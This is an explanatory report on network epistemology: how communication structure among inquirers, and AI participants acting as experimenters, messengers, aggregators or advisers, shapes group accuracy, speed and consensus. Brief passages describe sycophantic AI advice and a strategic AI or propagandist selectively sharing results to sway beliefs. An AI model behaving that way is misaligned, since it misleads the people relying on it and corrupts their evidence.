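# How AI participants change what a community of inquirers comes to believe

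## How is a community of inquirers modelled, and where does an AI fit in?

Network epistemology is the study of how the pattern of communication among inquirers affects what they come to believe. An inquirer is any member of a community, human or AI, who holds a belief on some question and can revise it, such as a doctor comparing two treatments, a forecaster, or someone checking a rumour. The field draws on economics, philosophy, physics, psychology and computer science, and its results are rarely simple. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman (2025) surveys the field and concludes that even whether more connections help or harm a group depends on what the group is trying to learn and who its members are.

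AI systems now take part in many communities of inquirers. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of published US news articles, and they point to systems already working as tutors, peer reviewers and scientists. In this report, an AI participant is an AI system whose outputs the other inquirers treat as evidence, advice or opinion. Such a participant could change whether a group reaches the truth, how fast it does so, and whether it splits into camps. The most exact tools for thinking about these effects come from models of human communities. These models fall into two families, in which inquirers exchange either test results or opinions.

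### The bandit model

In *Learning from Neighbors*, the economists Bala and Goyal (1996) built the model that most later work starts from. Their simulations concerned farmers trying to learn how productive a new crop was. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, reinterpreted the farmers as scientists. In both versions, the learners face a "bandit problem", named after "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler who faces several machines with unknown odds can learn about a machine only by playing it.

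*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) sets out the version that is simplest to follow. There are two options. Option A is familiar, and everyone knows that it succeeds half the time. Option B is new and succeeds with probability p = 0.5 + ε, where ε is a small positive number, so B is the better choice. The inquirers know only that B's success rate is either 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε. Each begins with a random credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, that the higher figure is right.

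Inquiry then goes in rounds. Each inquirer chooses the option that currently looks better, B if its credence is above 0.5 and A if it is below, and tries it n times. It then sees how many successes its network neighbours had and updates its credence on their results and its own. The simulation stops when every inquirer chooses A or every inquirer is nearly certain of B. Weatherall and colleagues set "nearly certain" at a credence of 0.99, and Zollman at 0.9999.

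The network determines who each inquirer's neighbours are. In a complete network, every inquirer sees everyone else's results. In a cycle, the inquirers form a ring and each sees only the results of the two beside it. With ten members, the complete network has 45 links and the cycle has 10. Most of the early results come from comparing these two networks with everything else equal.

The inquirers learn only from their neighbours' results. They do not infer that a neighbour who keeps choosing B must have seen something encouraging. Bala and Goyal call this "bounded Bayesian" learning and say they adopt it to keep the model tractable, since a fully rational inquirer would have to work out what everyone else had seen, whom they had learned it from, and what they had concluded.

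### Updating on a result

Suppose an inquirer tests B n times and gets k successes. If B is the better option, the probability of that result is proportional to p^k × (1−p)^(n−k). If B is the worse option, its success rate is 1−p, and the probability is proportional to (1−p)^k × p^(n−k). Weatherall (2025), in *Introduction to Network Epistemology*, gives both expressions. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by the ratio of the two, and most of the terms cancel:

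posterior odds = prior odds × (p/(1−p))^(2k−n)

Odds are credence divided by one minus credence, so a credence of 0.6 corresponds to odds of 1.5. The exponent 2k−n is the number of successes minus the number of failures, and the weight of the results depends only on this difference. Ten successes in eighteen tests therefore carry the same weight as two in two.

If p = 0.55, n = 10 and the inquirer starts with a credence of 0.6, five successes leave the credence unchanged. Four successes divide the odds by the square of p/(1−p), which is about 1.22. This lowers the credence to about 0.501, just high enough for the inquirer to continue testing B. Three successes lower it to about 0.40, and the inquirer stops testing B. An option that really succeeds 55% of the time yields three or fewer successes in about one in ten rounds of ten trials.

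The same arithmetic is easier to follow using log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because it replaces multiplication with addition. A credence of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, and a credence of 0.6 has log-odds of about 0.41. With p = 0.55, each success with B adds 0.2 and each failure subtracts 0.2. An average round of ten tests therefore adds only 0.2, while the typical swing due to chance, one standard deviation, is about 0.63. Because chance has a larger effect than the average gain in any single round, the truth becomes clear only as results accumulate. At the average pace, a lone inquirer starting from a credence of 0.6 would need about 21 rounds to reach 0.99. Ten inquirers who all tested B and pooled their results would need about two, which is the basic argument for sharing results.

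B's true success rate may be neither of the two values the inquirers consider. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) treats this case on the same log-odds scale and shows that the average step depends on which of the two hypotheses is closer to the true rate. If B succeeded 52% of the time, beliefs would still drift towards B on average, but at two fifths of the speed.

*The Accumulation of Imprecise Weights of Evidence* (Good, 2003) states that weights of evidence can simply be added when the pieces of evidence are statistically independent. An inquirer who hears about the same ten patients twice still has evidence from only ten patients. The basic model meets the independence condition because every result is new and comes directly from whoever produced it. Once intermediaries pass results on, independence is no longer guaranteed.

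### Why a group that settles on A stays there

In an example from Zollman, four medical researchers hold credences of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 that a new treatment beats the old one. The two with credences above 0.5 try it. The new treatment is in fact better, but both get mildly discouraging results. Such a result has probability 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so the chance of both getting one was 0.16. After all four share the results, their credences fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46, and nobody tries the new treatment again.

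From that point the group cannot correct itself, even though each researcher has applied Bayes' rule correctly at every step. Everyone now uses A, which succeeds half the time whether B is better or worse. Any run of results with A is therefore equally probable on both hypotheses, so the update multiplies the odds by 1 and credences stay the same. Only tests of B could restore confidence in it, and nobody sees a reason to run them.

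If the most confident of the four had not heard about her colleague's result, her confidence would have stayed at about 0.56 and she would have run another trial. This is the basic idea behind the Zollman effect, the finding that a group with fewer communication links can be more reliable, though slower, than one with more.

In this model, a group can get permanently stuck on the wrong answer only by abandoning a good new idea too early. If B is worse, whoever tests it keeps getting poor results until they give it up, and Zollman notes that the group is then certain to converge on the right answer. The model is therefore much less useful for studying communities that usually err by adopting bad new ideas too readily.

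A solitary inquirer does even worse, failing more than half the time when starting credences are random, as Weatherall points out. An inquirer who starts below 0.5 never tries B, and one who starts above it can abandon B after a bad run of results. Groups do better because their members disagree at first, so some test B and the doubters see the data. The literature calls this transient diversity, a period in which inquirers pursue different options before the group settles on one.

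The trap is permanent partly because inquirers always choose the option they currently think better. Weatherall notes that if they occasionally try the other option, the group always reaches the true consensus eventually. In a richer version of the model, inquirers are unsure of both success rates and assign probabilities to the possible values of each. Testing A then teaches them something, so a consensus on A is no longer strictly stable. Weatherall describes the results of the two versions as otherwise broadly similar.

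### Models in which inquirers share opinions

The averaging model, also known as DeGroot's model or linear pooling, represents people who share their conclusions without the data behind them. Each inquirer's next opinion is a weighted average of its own opinion and the others it hears. Under weak assumptions about the network, everyone ends up with the same opinion, which depends on who hears whom. Suppose three people stand in a line with opinions 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4. The two at the ends hear themselves and the person in the middle, who hears everybody, and all three weight what they hear equally. The plain average is 0.5, but the group converges on about 0.56 because the middle opinion has three sevenths of the influence rather than one third. Zollman's survey attributes this to double counting, because people respond to the same opinions again in every round and the well-connected get counted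 most often. The basic rule doesn't use evidence, so the group's final opinion can only be a weighted average of its members' initial opinions.

The bounded-confidence model, which Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause developed, differs only in that inquirers ignore opinions too far from their own. Suppose the limit is 0.3 and four people start at 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8. The first two settle at 0.15 and the last two at 0.75, because the pairs are too far apart to influence each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) reproduces runs of this model with 100 inquirers. When none of them received any evidence about the world, their opinions settled into eight clusters. When all of them, or only half, also received a noisy signal from the world, the whole population converged on a single opinion near the truth, at least with the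 settings in those runs.

The two families overlap somewhat. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) notes that other modellers have combined bandit problems with DeGroot-style averaging. The distinction between sharing results and sharing opinions still matters, because an AI can do either.

### Accuracy, speed and polarization

Collective accuracy is how close the group's beliefs are to the truth, or how often the group settles on the right answer. Zollman used the second measure, running each network 10,000 times and counting the runs that ended with everyone convinced of B. The two measures can give different results. A group where everyone holds a credence of 0.6 has the same average credence as a group where half the members are at 0.95 and half at 0.25, but everyone in the first group tests B, while only half of the second group does.

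Speed is the number of rounds a group takes to settle. Zollman averaged it over successful runs only, so a network can look fast and still fail often. Whether speed is worth some loss of accuracy depends on how harmful delay is compared with error, which no model determines.

Polarization is stable disagreement between camps that are still sharing evidence. The basic bandit model does not produce it. Bala and Goyal proved that in a connected society, one where some chain of links joins any two members, everyone expects the same payoff in the long run, so two camps cannot keep using options of unequal value forever. O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, also start from a network that tends towards a consensus, true or false. To get lasting camps, they had to change how inquirers treat evidence from others. So when a model shows polarization, it is worth asking which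 added assumption produced it.

Measuring it also takes some care. Zollman notes in his survey that the word covers many different concepts. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, give a good reason not to rely on the distance between two groups' estimates. They simulated inquirers studying combustion. Half observed the gas that burning takes up, and half observed the change in the solid's mass. The two halves' numerical predictions still differed in a control condition where each inquirer had only one model of the world and there were no rival theories to disagree about.

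### Where an AI fits

Marchal and colleagues list parts that AI agents may come to play in producing knowledge, including scientist, historian, forecaster, archivist, educator, companion and influencer. Their list is conceptual and does not include a network model. For modelling, these labels matter less than what the AI sends to the other inquirers, and grouping AIs by what they send gives four roles.

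An AI experimenter runs its own tests and reports the results. In the bandit model, it is one more inquirer, possibly a very productive one. If it ran 100 tests of B in a round while each human colleague ran 10, its results would on average move its neighbours' log-odds ten times as far as a colleague's.

A messenger passes on results that others produced, as a search tool or a summary of the literature does. It adds no data but changes who sees which data, and this is where the independence condition begins to matter. If the inquirer from the worked example, with a credence of 0.6, learns from a colleague of a trial with three successes in ten, the correct new credence is 0.40. If the inquirer then sees the same trial in an AI summary, does not recognise it and counts it as new evidence, credence falls to 0.23, even though both reports were true.

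An aggregator forms its output from the group's current beliefs and feeds it back to the group. For example, a system might read what people have posted on a question and tell them what the group currently thinks. An aggregator fits most naturally into the averaging model, as an extra member that many of the others listen to and whose opinion is a blend of theirs.

The adviser is harder to model because it tells an individual what to believe or do, whereas inquirers in the bandit model learn only from results. A modeller can treat the advice as one more opinion to average in, or as evidence of known reliability. In the second case, if the adviser is right four times in five, whichever option is better, its recommendation multiplies the odds in favour of the recommended option by four, about as much as seven net successes with B in the worked example. This figure holds only if the advice draws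 on evidence the inquirer has not already counted. It also fails if the AI is sycophantic, meaning that it tends to give users responses that fit what they already believe. If the AI would recommend B to a user who favours B whatever the facts were, its recommendation is not evidence that B is better.

A single chatbot can fill several of these roles, and in each it can be honest, biased or strategic. An honest participant reports what it has without slanting it, though it can still mislead through bad luck, as the two optimistic researchers did. A biased one slants its output in a consistent direction, perhaps because of its training data, without anyone intending the effect. A strategic one chooses its output to influence what others believe, for instance because an operator has set it that task. Weatherall and colleagues modelled a propagandist who uses selective sharing, which means passing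 on only those genuine results of others that favour one side. In the same paper, they found that journalists who merely try to be "fair" to both sides can produce similar effects without malice.

Most of the founding models contain no AI. Bala and Goyal had farmers and consumers in mind, Zollman had medical researchers, and Weatherall and colleagues had the tobacco industry. Conclusions drawn by putting an AI into one of these roles are only as good as the match between the AI and the inquirer it replaces. One exception is *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026), which simulates networked scientists who search a landscape of possible solutions with AI guidance. Other recent work discusses AI without simulating it. Hallgren and colleagues note the growing use of language models in science and recommend that an AI meant to help science should be able to hold more than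 one theory at a time. This may well be right, but their simulation tests only generic reasoners choosing between the phlogiston and oxygen theories of combustion.

The empirical evidence for these models is patchy even for human groups. Zollman's survey reports two experiments that confirmed the averaging model's prediction that group estimates lean towards the initial guesses of the best-connected members. Another experiment contradicted the model because a sparser network outperformed the complete one. Many of the large-scale predictions remain untested.

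AI participants raise a further problem about independence. In the bandit model, chance affects each inquirer's test of B separately, so bad luck for one doesn't make bad luck for another more likely. Marchal and colleagues warn that widely used AI agents may share overlapping training data and similar objectives, and so converge in how they frame problems and weigh evidence. If a thousand people consult what is in effect the same system, its mistakes will not average out across them, and a modeller who treats it as a thousand separate inquirers will overstate how much the group knows.

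## Does an honest AI help a group find the truth?

An honest AI participant can run larger studies, so that each result rests on more data. It can also increase the number of inquirers and give them more or faster links to one another, for example by summarising every new result for a whole field on the day it appears. All three changes would usually help if evidence arrived regardless of what the group chose to test. In the bandit model, however, evidence about option B arrives only while somebody is still testing it, so extra links can do harm.

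### How full sharing can end the search too soon

Zollman compared three networks with between three and ten members: the cycle, the complete network (where everybody shares results with everybody else) and the wheel, which is a cycle plus one member in the middle linked to everybody. B had a success rate of 0.501 against 0.5 for A, and each study consisted of 1,000 trials. The cycle settled on B most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. With ten members, the complete network reaches the right answer in about 89% of runs and the cycle in about 97%, a gap known as the Zollman effect.

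The difference comes from how widely an unlucky result spreads. When B, the better option, has a success rate of 0.501, about 46% of 1,000-trial studies yield fewer than 500 successes and so count against it. In a complete network everyone sees each of these studies at once, whereas in a cycle only the neighbours do, so members further round the ring keep testing B.

Zollman compared the complete network with the most reliable one in groups of six. After a disappointing round, four times as many members changed options in the complete network as in the most reliable one. When only one member was still testing B, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have no testers in the next round. Credences in the complete network were closer to 0.5, so a single bad result could more easily make the last tester switch.

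Sparse links therefore protect transient diversity, which gives B's good results time to accumulate. Sparse networks are also slower, because good results take longer to spread. Zollman then simulated every possible network of three to six members and found that density, the share of possible links that exist, predicted success better than any other common measure. Four of the five most reliable six-member networks had just enough links to keep everyone connected. The five fastest had every possible link or were missing at most three.

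An AI whose results everyone reads would be the hub of the network. In Bala and Goyal's model, an infinitely long line of inquirers who see only their neighbours is certain to find the truth, given mild assumptions about their initial beliefs. But the group can fail once everyone can also see a small "royal family". In Zollman's six-member networks, however, success had no correlation with how unequally the links were distributed. Failure seems to come more from the number of links than from having a hub.

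In the history of peptic ulcer research, good-faith researchers dropped a correct idea after one misleading result. Researchers had reported bacteria in the stomach since the nineteenth century, and some suspected that bacteria caused ulcers. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living there and attributed the earlier sightings to contamination. Palmer had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. The study was careful and widely read, and for about twenty years hardly anyone pursued the bacterial theory. It turned out to be right, and Robin Warren and Barry Marshall received a Nobel Prize for it in 2005. A single case can't establish that sharing fewer results would have been better.

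### The effect needs a hard problem

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations over a much wider range of settings, with success rates for B from 0.501 to 0.7, groups of 4 to 100, and at least 10,000 runs per setting. With ten members and 1,000 trials per study, the cycle's advantage was under two percentage points when B's success rate was 0.51, and zero from 0.525 upwards. With the rate held at 0.51, the advantage was larger when the studies were smaller. In their runs of this model, the complete network was never more reliable than the cycle, but over most of the range the two were equally reliable and the cycle was slower.

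Group size mattered as well. With Zollman's original settings and 100 members, the complete network found the truth in 99.12% of runs and the cycle found it in every run. The cycle took 1,977 rounds on average, about a hundred times as long as the complete network's 20, for a gain of less than one percentage point.

The update rule explains why study size and the size of B's advantage have similar effects. When ε is small, a study of n trials moves log-odds towards the truth by about 8nε² on average, and chance typically shifts them by about 4ε√n. Both depend only on nε², so nε² is a reasonable measure of how informative a study is. For 1,000 trials, it is 0.001 at a success rate of 0.501, 0.1 at 0.51 and about 0.6 at 0.525. At those rates, the chance that a study yields fewer successes than failures is 46%, 25% and 5%. Ten trials at p = 0.55 give 0.025, the same as 1,000 trials at 0.505,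 so the small studies in the worked examples are in the range where full sharing still carries some risk.

An AI experimenter can reduce this difficulty by running larger studies. At p = 0.55, a study of ten trials has a 26% chance of producing fewer successes than failures. With 100 trials the chance is 13%, and with 1,000 it is under 0.1%. When the two options are very close, a study needs far more trials. At p = 0.501, it needs a hundred times as many as at 0.51 to be equally informative. An AI that works through computer simulations might manage that, but one that depends on patients probably could not.

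Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner find the advice to cut links odd. The Zollman effect appears when good data are scarce, so the advice amounts to telling inquirers to ignore data when they have the least of it. They prefer that inquirers keep investigating both options and require more data before confirming or rejecting a theory. Either remedy guards against giving up too early and still lets everyone use all the results. Their 2016 preprint called decreasing connectivity "a robustly poor recommendation", a phrase the published abstract drops. The abstract's more cautious conclusion seems right, since nobody has a good sense of which real communities fall in the range where the effect occurs.

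### More inquirers help most when they differ

*Group problem solving* (Jonard, Reijula and Marengo, 2024) extended the comparison to groups of up to 96. Its inquirers were unsure about both options, which had success rates of 0.5 and 0.49. After 2,000 rounds, fewer links consistently helped only groups of eight or fewer. Groups of twelve or more did best with about 35% of the possible links. With 10,000 rounds, the advantage of sparse links extended to groups of twelve, and the best density for larger groups fell to about 20%. Large, very sparse groups stayed diverse for too long, so the better option had not spread to everyone when the simulation ended. Rosenstock and colleagues let their cycles run until they settled, which may be why they never saw this delay reduce accuracy.

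Groups with the same average accuracy can also fail in different ways. Jonard and colleagues found that in groups of 48, a very sparse network and a fairly dense one both ended with about 80% of members, on average, favouring the better option. In the sparse network, most members were right in nearly every run, whereas in the dense network the whole group was right in about three runs out of four and wrong in the rest. Someone who relies on the majority's advice might well prefer the sparse network.

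A larger worry about AI participants is that ten copies of one AI may help a group less than ten independent inquirers would. Much of the groups' success in the model comes from the random spread of starting credences. If ten inquirers start with independent random credences, the chance that none starts above 0.5, so that nobody tests B, is about 1 in 1,000. If the ten are copies of one AI that share a single random starting credence, the chance is 1 in 2. Copies would be much less useful for making sure that somebody starts testing, but they would still be useful once they were testing, because each would run its own independent trials.

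### What the public ends up believing

Most people who hold a view on a scientific question never test anything. Ferrari, Lammers and Wenmackers (2025), in *How the Structure of Scientific Communities Could Affect the Public Uptake*, added 20 such citizens to a community of 20 scientists. A neutral channel passed every scientist's results to every citizen, which is roughly what an honest AI messenger would do. All the citizens began with credences below 0.5.

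In random networks with p = 0.55 and five trials per study, closer links among the scientists made them more likely to end up right but made the public less likely to. When scientists had no links to one another, fewer than half of them ended up favouring B, but all the citizens did. An isolated scientist who gives up on B after a bad run sees no evidence that could change their mind. Other scientists have better luck and keep testing B, and the public sees all their results. When scientists share everything, they are more likely to give up on B together, and the public then gets no more results. This is probably how the trap Zollman described affects the public.

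The result for scientists conflicts with Zollman's ordering. One possible reason is that Ferrari and colleagues counted the share of scientists who ended up favouring B and let their networks become very sparse. A scientist with no links cannot recover, whereas everyone on Zollman's cycle has two neighbours. The pattern changed again when the inquirers had an affinity bias, meaning they trusted results less when these came from people whose credences differed from their own. Moderately dense links among scientists then worked best for both scientists and the public, but few networks led even half the public to the right view.

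This model doesn't include an AI, but if it carries over, an AI that reports results to the public is safer than one that links the scientists, because citizens' beliefs don't influence which option anyone tests. Safety also depends on who shares with whom. In *Free information disrupts even Bayesian crowds*, Stein, Cruz and colleagues (2026) simulated honest, perfectly rational agents and found that exchanging more evidence at each meeting worked best when the agents met at random and worst when they mostly met others who already agreed with them.

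### An AI that keeps testing

Suppose B is better than A, but a group has settled on A, and every member has a credence of only 0.2 that B is better. Under the ordinary rules, the group stays with A permanently. Now add an AI that runs ten trials of B every round, whatever the group believes, and reports all its results to everyone.

With p = 0.55, the AI's successes outnumber its failures by one per round on average. Raising credence from 0.2 to 0.99 takes a lead of 30 successes, so the AI's data alone would be enough after about 30 rounds on average. Bad luck can delay this, and credence still has about a 9% chance of being below 0.5 after 30 rounds. But the group is no longer stuck in the false consensus, because new evidence keeps arriving and on average it favours the truth.

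The other members would probably shorten the wait. A lead of seven successes, which takes about seven rounds at the average pace, raises their credence above 0.5. B then looks better to them too, so they test it themselves. If there are ten of them, the rest of the increase in credence takes only about two more rounds.

If B is actually worse, with a success rate of 0.45, the AI's stubbornness loses an average of half a success per round. It could also raise false hopes about B. But when a hypothesis is false, the chance that honest evidence will ever multiply its odds by k is at most 1/k. Raising a credence from 0.2 to 0.5 multiplies the odds by 4, so the chance of that is at most 1 in 4, and further tests would tend to lower the credence again. The chance of ever reaching 0.99 from 0.2 is at most about 1 in 400.

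An AI like this acts as the exploratory inquirer that Rosenstock and colleagues recommend. In Zollman's 2010 version of the model, stubborn inquirers, who started with strong opinions, also preserved diversity for longer, but when they had few links as well, some groups still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. An AI that keeps testing has an advantage over stubborn believers because it can update its opinion honestly and continue the trials whatever it comes to believe.

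Persistent testing may also make links safer. Rosenstock and colleagues describe a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman in which inquirers sometimes try the option they think worse. The cycle did better than the complete network when inquirers rarely explored, and worse when they explored often. Both differences faded as the problem became easier.

This requires someone to decide that the AI should keep testing B, and to fund the trials. If the AI instead chooses whichever option currently looks better, as the humans in the model do, it will stop testing B when they stop.

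### One study reported five times

Honest AIs can also mislead a group without adding any false information. Suppose a ten-trial study of B records only four successes through bad luck. Five AI systems report it accurately, each in its own words, and readers mistake the reports for five separate studies.

Four successes and six failures should reduce the odds on B to 67% of their former value, but counting the study five times reduces them to about 13%. A reader who began at a credence of 0.8 should end at 0.73 and keep testing B, but instead ends at 0.35 and stops. Five separate studies of ten trials each would produce 20 or fewer successes in total only about 2% of the time. A single study produces four or fewer about 26% of the time, so repetition makes ordinary bad luck look like strong evidence.

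The effect on the group is larger. Suppose ten inquirers with random starting credences all read about this study before choosing what to test. If they count it once, anyone who started above 0.6 continues with B, and the chance that all ten abandon it is about 0.6%. If they count it five times, only those who started above 0.88 continue, and that chance rises to about 28%.

Repeating a lucky study distorts belief just as much in the other direction. But in the bandit model that error tends to correct itself, because readers who become too confident in B test it.

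People don't seem to discount repeated information properly, judging by an experiment by Corazzini and colleagues that Zollman's survey cites. AI readers may do somewhat better with exact copies, which are an easier case than paraphrases of the same study. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested strongly discounted exact repetition. It also warns that three messages from agents that share a model family, a collection of documents or a tool may contain much less independent information than their number suggests.

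A similar problem arises when AIs give their own judgements instead of passing on results. On one set of tests in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with the 13% expected by chance. More accurate models tended to agree more often when both were wrong.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) estimates how much correlated errors weaken a panel of AI judges deciding which of two responses is better. It uses a standard formula in which n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to n/(1 + (n−1)ρ) independent judges. Ten judges, built from five small models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were individually right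 more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. When every AI repeats the same study, the correlation is 1 and the formula gives one independent judge, however many AIs there are.

These figures measure how much information a panel adds, and they aren't a reason to include weak models just for variety. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, the panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models (91.5% against 93.3%).

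Asking more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem for numerical estimates either. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates by fifteen models and found that the models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. If their biases were independent, combining the fifteen estimates would reduce the bias by a factor of about 3.9, but in two of the comparisons it hardly reduced the bias at all.

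If every AI report identifies the original study, readers can avoid counting that study more than once. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) proposes recording reviewers' assessments before they see one another's, and keeping track of which model produced each one. That would stop one AI's mistake from spreading to the others through discussion, but it would not remove mistakes the models already share. This is one reason to value an AI that runs new trials over one that offers another opinion.

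### Which kinds of help are safe

In the bandit model, it seems safe and helpful to run more trials per study, add inquirers who run their own trials, and have an AI keep testing an unpopular option, provided that the trials are sound and someone has the resources to run them. More reports are safe only if readers can tell when two of them describe the same data. More links between inquirers save a great deal of time on easy questions with little or no loss of accuracy, but on hard questions they can make small groups stop searching too early.

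A community rarely knows in advance which kind of question it faces, because that depends on how much better B is, which is what the community is trying to find out. A group that wants an AI to speed up sharing would therefore benefit from having it also keep some tests of the less popular option running. This assumes that everyone reports honestly. If someone is selecting results to mislead the group, a slow consensus can become a weakness, because it leaves more time for those results to sway people.

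## What happens when an AI learns from the group and then informs it?

A chatbot that is retrained on what people write online and then answers their questions is roughly an aggregator, an AI that feeds the group's own beliefs back to it. It runs no tests, so it adds no evidence, but it can still change what the group ends up believing by changing how much each member's opinion counts. People also repeat its answers, so its later training data include some of its earlier output.

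*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed model of this loop. It adds an aggregator to the averaging model, in which inquirers share their opinions about some number but not the data behind them.

### The aggregator model

Each inquirer starts with one private signal, which is the true value plus a random error. The errors are independent, all signals are equally reliable, and no further evidence arrives, so the group's best estimate is the simple average of all the signals. The learning gap is the distance between that average and the belief the group settles on. A group with a gap of zero can still be wrong, because the errors in its signals may not average to zero.

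Two updates happen in every round. The AI's output a moves towards a weighted average of the inquirers' opinions p, and each inquirer mixes the opinions of others with the AI's output:

a(t+1) = ρ × a(t) + (1 − ρ) × [α₁p₁(t) + α₂p₂(t) + … + αₙpₙ(t)]

pᵢ(t+1) = (1 − βᵢ) × [average of the opinions i hears, weighted by i's trust in each] + βᵢ × a(t)

The training weights α add up to 1 and set how much each person's opinion counts in the AI's average. People who post a lot, or whom a platform makes more visible, have larger weights. Reliance, β, is the share of an inquirer's new opinion that comes from the AI. Persistence, ρ, is the share of its previous output that the AI keeps each round, so the AI updates more slowly when ρ is higher. (Earlier, ρ stood for the correlation between AI judges' errors.) The AI begins with no view of its own. Its first output, produced before it has influenced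 anybody, is the weighted average of the private signals.

Under mild conditions everyone converges on the same number, so this model cannot produce lasting camps. Acemoglu and colleagues derive an exact formula for that number. If everyone relies on the AI equally, it simplifies to

final belief = w × (AI's first output) + (1 − w) × (a weighted average of opinions after the first exchange), where w = β/(β + 1 − ρ)

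With β = 0.2, the AI's first output makes up 18% of the final belief when ρ is 0.1 and 67% when ρ is 0.9. An AI that updates slowly (high ρ) therefore preserves more of what people thought early on, which is valuable only if its first output gave each person the right weight.

### Three people and an AI

Suppose a group has two majority members and one minority member. Each majority member gives a weight of 0.45 to their own opinion, 0.45 to the other majority member's and 0.10 to the minority member's. The minority member gives 0.60 to their own opinion and 0.20 to each of the others'. The majority members' signals are both 0 and the minority member's is 1, so the simple average of the signals is 0.333.

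Without an AI, the group settles on 0.200. The minority member has a fifth of the influence instead of a third, so the learning gap is 0.133.

Now add an AI on which everyone relies with β = 0.2, and which gives all three people equal training weights. Its first output is 0.333, exactly the right answer. Meanwhile the three have talked, and their opinions are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, with an average of only 0.267. An AI with ρ = 0.1 follows them most of the way down, to 0.273, whereas one with ρ = 0.9 stays at 0.327. The same thing happens on a smaller scale in later rounds. The exact formula gives these results, along with those for an AI that trains on only one side:

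| Whose opinions the AI trains on | Final belief, fast updating (ρ = 0.1) | Learning gap | Final belief, slow updating (ρ = 0.9) | Learning gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 0.133 | 0.200 | 0.133 |
| Everyone's equally | 0.242 | 0.091 | 0.296 | 0.037 |
| The majority's only | 0.136 | 0.197 | 0.056 | 0.278 |
| The minority's only | 0.455 | 0.121 | 0.778 | 0.444 |

Slow updating more than halves the remaining gap when the training weights are equal, but makes the outcome worse when they are lopsided. Even an AI that trains only on the minority does slightly better than no AI if it updates fast, because discussion dilutes its bias. If it updates slowly, it is by far the worst option.

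The AI makes no difference at any speed if its training weights match the influence people already have, which here means 80% for the majority and 20% for the minority. To reduce the gap, it has to give the minority more than 20%. Any larger share helps when updating is fast (ρ = 0.1), but the share must also stay below 57% when updating is slow (ρ = 0.9). If the developer knows the community this well, slow updating therefore leaves less room for error in the weights.

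### Training weights that work in any community

In practice, a developer doesn't know who listens to whom or how heavily each group relies on the AI. Suppose that only the minority member in the example uses the AI, with β = 0.8. With equal training weights and fast updating, the gap is now 0.145, which is worse than with no AI. The minority member has replaced much of their own opinion, the only one based on the signal of 1, with an output that soon reflects mostly what the majority thinks. With the same weights and slow updating, the gap is 0.077, which is still better than with no AI.

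Acemoglu and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their community has a majority "island" and a minority island, and its homophily, h, is how many times more likely a link is within an island than between islands. Training weights *robustly* improve learning if they shrink the gap for every h in a given range and for every combination of reliance levels in the two islands. There is a threshold for ρ above which some range of training weights is robust in this sense and below which no range is, however narrow.

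The proof shows only that the threshold is at least 0.5, but it can be much higher. If the majority is twice the size of the minority and h can range from 5 to 41, the threshold is about 0.98 by the paper's formulas, so the AI may replace only about 2% of its output per round. If h is at most 10, the threshold falls to about 0.90. A round is one exchange of opinions and has no fixed length in days, so a company can't use these numbers to decide how often to retrain its model.

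The standard is very demanding. The training weights must work at h = 41, where majority members give 99% of their weight to their own island, and also when one island follows the AI almost completely and the other almost entirely ignores it. For a single known community, the same paper shows that some training weights reduce the gap at any updating speed. The theorem therefore shows that, with fast updating, no single choice of training weights is safe in every community the developer might face. This is weaker than the claim that fast updating makes an AI harmful.

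Giving the minority island more than half the training weight improves learning only at intermediate levels of segregation, even when both islands rely on the AI equally and not too much. In a well-mixed community, the extra weight overcorrects. In a highly segregated one, the islands exchange too little for the majority's opinions to correct the AI's tilt toward the minority. If the majority is twice as large as the minority and both rely on the AI equally, giving the majority more than 80% of the training weight always widens the gap, and more segregation makes it worse.

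### Local aggregators and one global one

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare a single global AI with two local ones, each specialised in one topic. Their model has two islands, each with first-hand information about one topic and none about the other. Each local AI trains only on the island that is informed about its topic, and that island relies on it more than the other does. The local AIs resemble local newspapers, professional bodies and AI models trained on a particular field.

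Suppose again that the majority is twice the size of the minority and h = 5. For each topic, let 1 be the belief that the informed island's signals support. People who know nothing about a topic start at 0, and others average that 0 in as if it were an opinion. Without any AI, the gap is 0.24 on the majority's topic and 0.76 on the minority's. With local AIs, the gaps shrink to 0.12 and 0.44 when ρ = 0.5 and reliance is 0.3 on the informed island and 0.1 on the other.

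A global AI uses the same training weights for both topics. If it produces belief p on the majority's topic, it produces 1 − p on the minority's, so the two gaps always add up to 1. With local AIs, they add up to less than 1. The global AI must therefore do worse on at least one topic, which is essentially the whole proof.

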